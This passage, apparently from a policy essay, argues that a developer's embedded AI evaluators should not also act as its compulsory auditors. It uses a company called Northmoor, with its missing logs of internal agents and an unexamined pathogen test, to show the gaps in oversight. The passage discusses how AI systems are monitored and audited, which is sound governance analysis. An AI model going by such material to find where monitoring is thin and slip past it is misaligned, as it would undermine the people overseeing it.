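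If a developer appointed its embedded evaluators as its auditors too, they would be judging systems they had helped to repair. If Northmoor's evaluators had recommended a new monitoring design in March, they would be poorly placed to decide in November that the design was a mistake. A developer may still be tempted to combine the roles to save money, since the yearly Illinois audits will be compulsory whether or not it hosts evaluators, and a resident team could prepare one faster than anyone else.

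The separate team may be most useful on subjects the embedded team was never asked to examine. Evaluators who sat beside Northmoor's engineers and watched its internal agents would probably have found the missing logs within weeks. But they might have worked there for years without opening the multiple-choice test about pathogens, because it belonged to another department and their agreement didn't cover it.
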